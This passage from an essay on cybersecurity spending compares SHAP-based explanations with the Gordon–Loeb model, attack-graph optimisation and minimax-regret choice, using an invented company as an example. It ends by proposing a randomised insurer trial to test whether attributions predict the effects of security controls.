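Economists and computer scientists have worked on security budgets for more than twenty years without SHAP or LIME. The best-known result is the Gordon–Loeb model, published in 2002, which addresses how much to spend on protecting one set of information. Its net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where v is the current probability of a breach, L is the loss a breach would cause, z is the extra spending, and S(z, v) is the breach probability after that spending. Spending should continue until another dollar lowers the expected loss by only one dollar. The model assumes that each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

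*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) uses the example of an invented manufacturer that spends in steps of $1 million. The table shows two of its databases, each worth $100 million. The paper assumes that spending reduces risk fastest where vulnerability is highest.

| | Breach probability 20% | Breach probability 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no extra spending | $20.0 million | $80.0 million |
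| Saved by the 1st million | $10.0 million | $70.0 million |
| Saved by the 2nd million | $3.3 million | $7.0 million |
| Saved by the 3rd million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Saved by the 4th million | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |

The lower-risk database gets $4 million and the higher-risk one gets $3 million, so ranking them by a model's predicted risk gives the wrong order for spending.

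For two broad classes of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss. Others later extended the rule to many more cases, but Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example in which the best amount reaches 50%. The rule is still a useful check. If the invented company with two controls has a 10% yearly chance of a breach, its expected loss is 200,000 and the limit is about 74,000, slightly less than the 80,000 that both controls would cost.

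The Gordon–Loeb model doesn't show which controls to buy. To choose controls, researchers often use an attack graph, in which the points are levels of access and the arrows are the steps an intruder can take between them. Each control lowers the chance of success on certain arrows. Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, give a small example with four controls and a budget for two. The controls cut an intruder's chance of success on the steps they cover to 40%, 50%, 20% and 10%.

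Buying the last two, which look strongest, leaves one route to the database unprotected, so the intruder still succeeds with certainty. The best pair is the 40% control and the 20% control, which together lower the intruder's best chance of success to 40%. No control reduces the overall risk on its own, so testing them one at a time would give all four a score of zero.

Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, built this method into a tool and applied it to the control system of a medium-sized utility. The tool plots the best protection for each level of spending, and a manager can read the plot without knowing how the calculation works. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, also counted indirect costs, such as slower work or staff finding ways around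 a control. In their simulation, the best results came from first working out how to use each control against an attacker, then choosing the combination that fits the budget.

These methods share a big weakness with the SHAP route, because both depend on someone's estimate of how well each control works. Zhang and Malacaria acknowledge that such figures rely heavily on expert judgment. They ask how to measure the effectiveness of a firewall that nobody has ever breached, since it may not have met a good attacker. In an attack-graph model, though, the effectiveness figures are explicit, so a critic can change one and rerun the calculation. Anyone who reads a SHAP score as an effect is making the same kind of guess without stating it.

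Zhang and Malacaria's answer is to choose controls that do reasonably well across many possible sets of figures. One version uses *regret*, the gap between a choice and the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Applied to the invented company, with regret measured in money and the two effects simply added:

| Purchase | Net gain if the SHAP scores are the effects | Net gain with the other effects | Largest regret |
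|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Log review only | 70,000 | −30,000 | 60,000 |
| Two-factor login only | 10,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Both | 80,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

A manager who couldn't tell which set of effects was right would buy both controls. This is a reasonable use of the SHAP scores, as one guess among several, but the answer depends on which guesses the manager includes. In Zhang and Malacaria's simulations, a less pessimistic rule, minimising the product of the risks across all the cases, gave better average protection.

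### The best case for explanations

An explanation can suggest what to investigate. If SHAP ranks missing log review highest, the invented company could check its last ten incidents and count how many its logs would have revealed earlier. That might take a few days, far less than a year of log review. The company could also find that it has nobody to read the logs, which would suggest that staffing is the real problem.

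Some decisions need only a prediction. A group with fifty subsidiaries might send its security auditors first to those with the highest predicted risk, and the auditors could use the SHAP scores to decide where to start looking. If the scores reflect staffing rather than log review, the auditors will probably find that out on site, before the group buys anything based on the scores.

An explanation can also help justify a choice to a board, as Ho and colleagues intend. A security manager who has chosen five controls by optimisation has to defend them to directors who will not read it. Shares that add up to the total risk reduction are easy to follow, but they should appear beside each control's cost and the protection the company would lose by dropping it. Dropping either of the overlapping email products would lose 2 points of protection, which are worth less than the product's price. A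 director who saw only the product's share of 4 points would have no reason to ask about this. A neat chart may also make the experts' underlying guesses look like measurements.

### A study that would settle the question

None of the 18 studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* randomly assigned firms to have a security control or not. A randomised trial could test directly whether attributions predict the effects of controls. An insurer would be well placed to run one, because it has many customers and learns about their losses when they claim.

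The insurer would first train a model on past claims and publish each control's SHAP score, along with the effect it implies. It would then offer a year of log review to a randomly chosen group of customers. A separate random draw would decide who gets two-factor login, so that some firms get both controls, some get one and some get neither. Comparing the groups would show what each control does and how much their effects overlap. The scores would count as a guide to spending only if the effects they implied came close to the measured ones, or at least ranked the controls correctly.

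The trial would have to be large. The insurer would need about 2,000 firms with log review and 2,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting, in one year, a drop in the annual breach rate from 10% to 7.5%, the invented company's break-even point. Detecting a drop of 1 percentage point would take about 13,500 firms in each group. At the invented price of 50,000 a firm, log review alone would cost 100 million even in the smaller trial.

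Randomising advice would be much cheaper. Insurers already encourage customers to adopt particular controls, so they could give one group recommendations based on SHAP scores, another group recommendations from an optimisation method that uses the same data, and a third group their usual checklist. All three groups would need similar budgets. The main outcome would be breaches, because a few enormous losses could distort any comparison of money, but the insurer should also report spending plus losses. If better advice cut the share of firms breached each year from 10% to 8%, following about 1,200 firms per group for three years would probably be enough to detect the difference. If some firms ignored their advice, the difference would be smaller and the trial would need more firms.

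Insurance creates two practical problems for the trial. Pain and Romanosky report that most insurers have a limited view of their clients' internal security. The insurer would therefore need independent checks that the controls were running, since a firm that buys log review may still leave the logs unread. Pain and Romanosky also report that some customers avoid insurers' prevention services because they worry that sharing information will affect their future prices or cover. The insurer would have to promise that nothing a firm disclosed in the trial would affect its premium.
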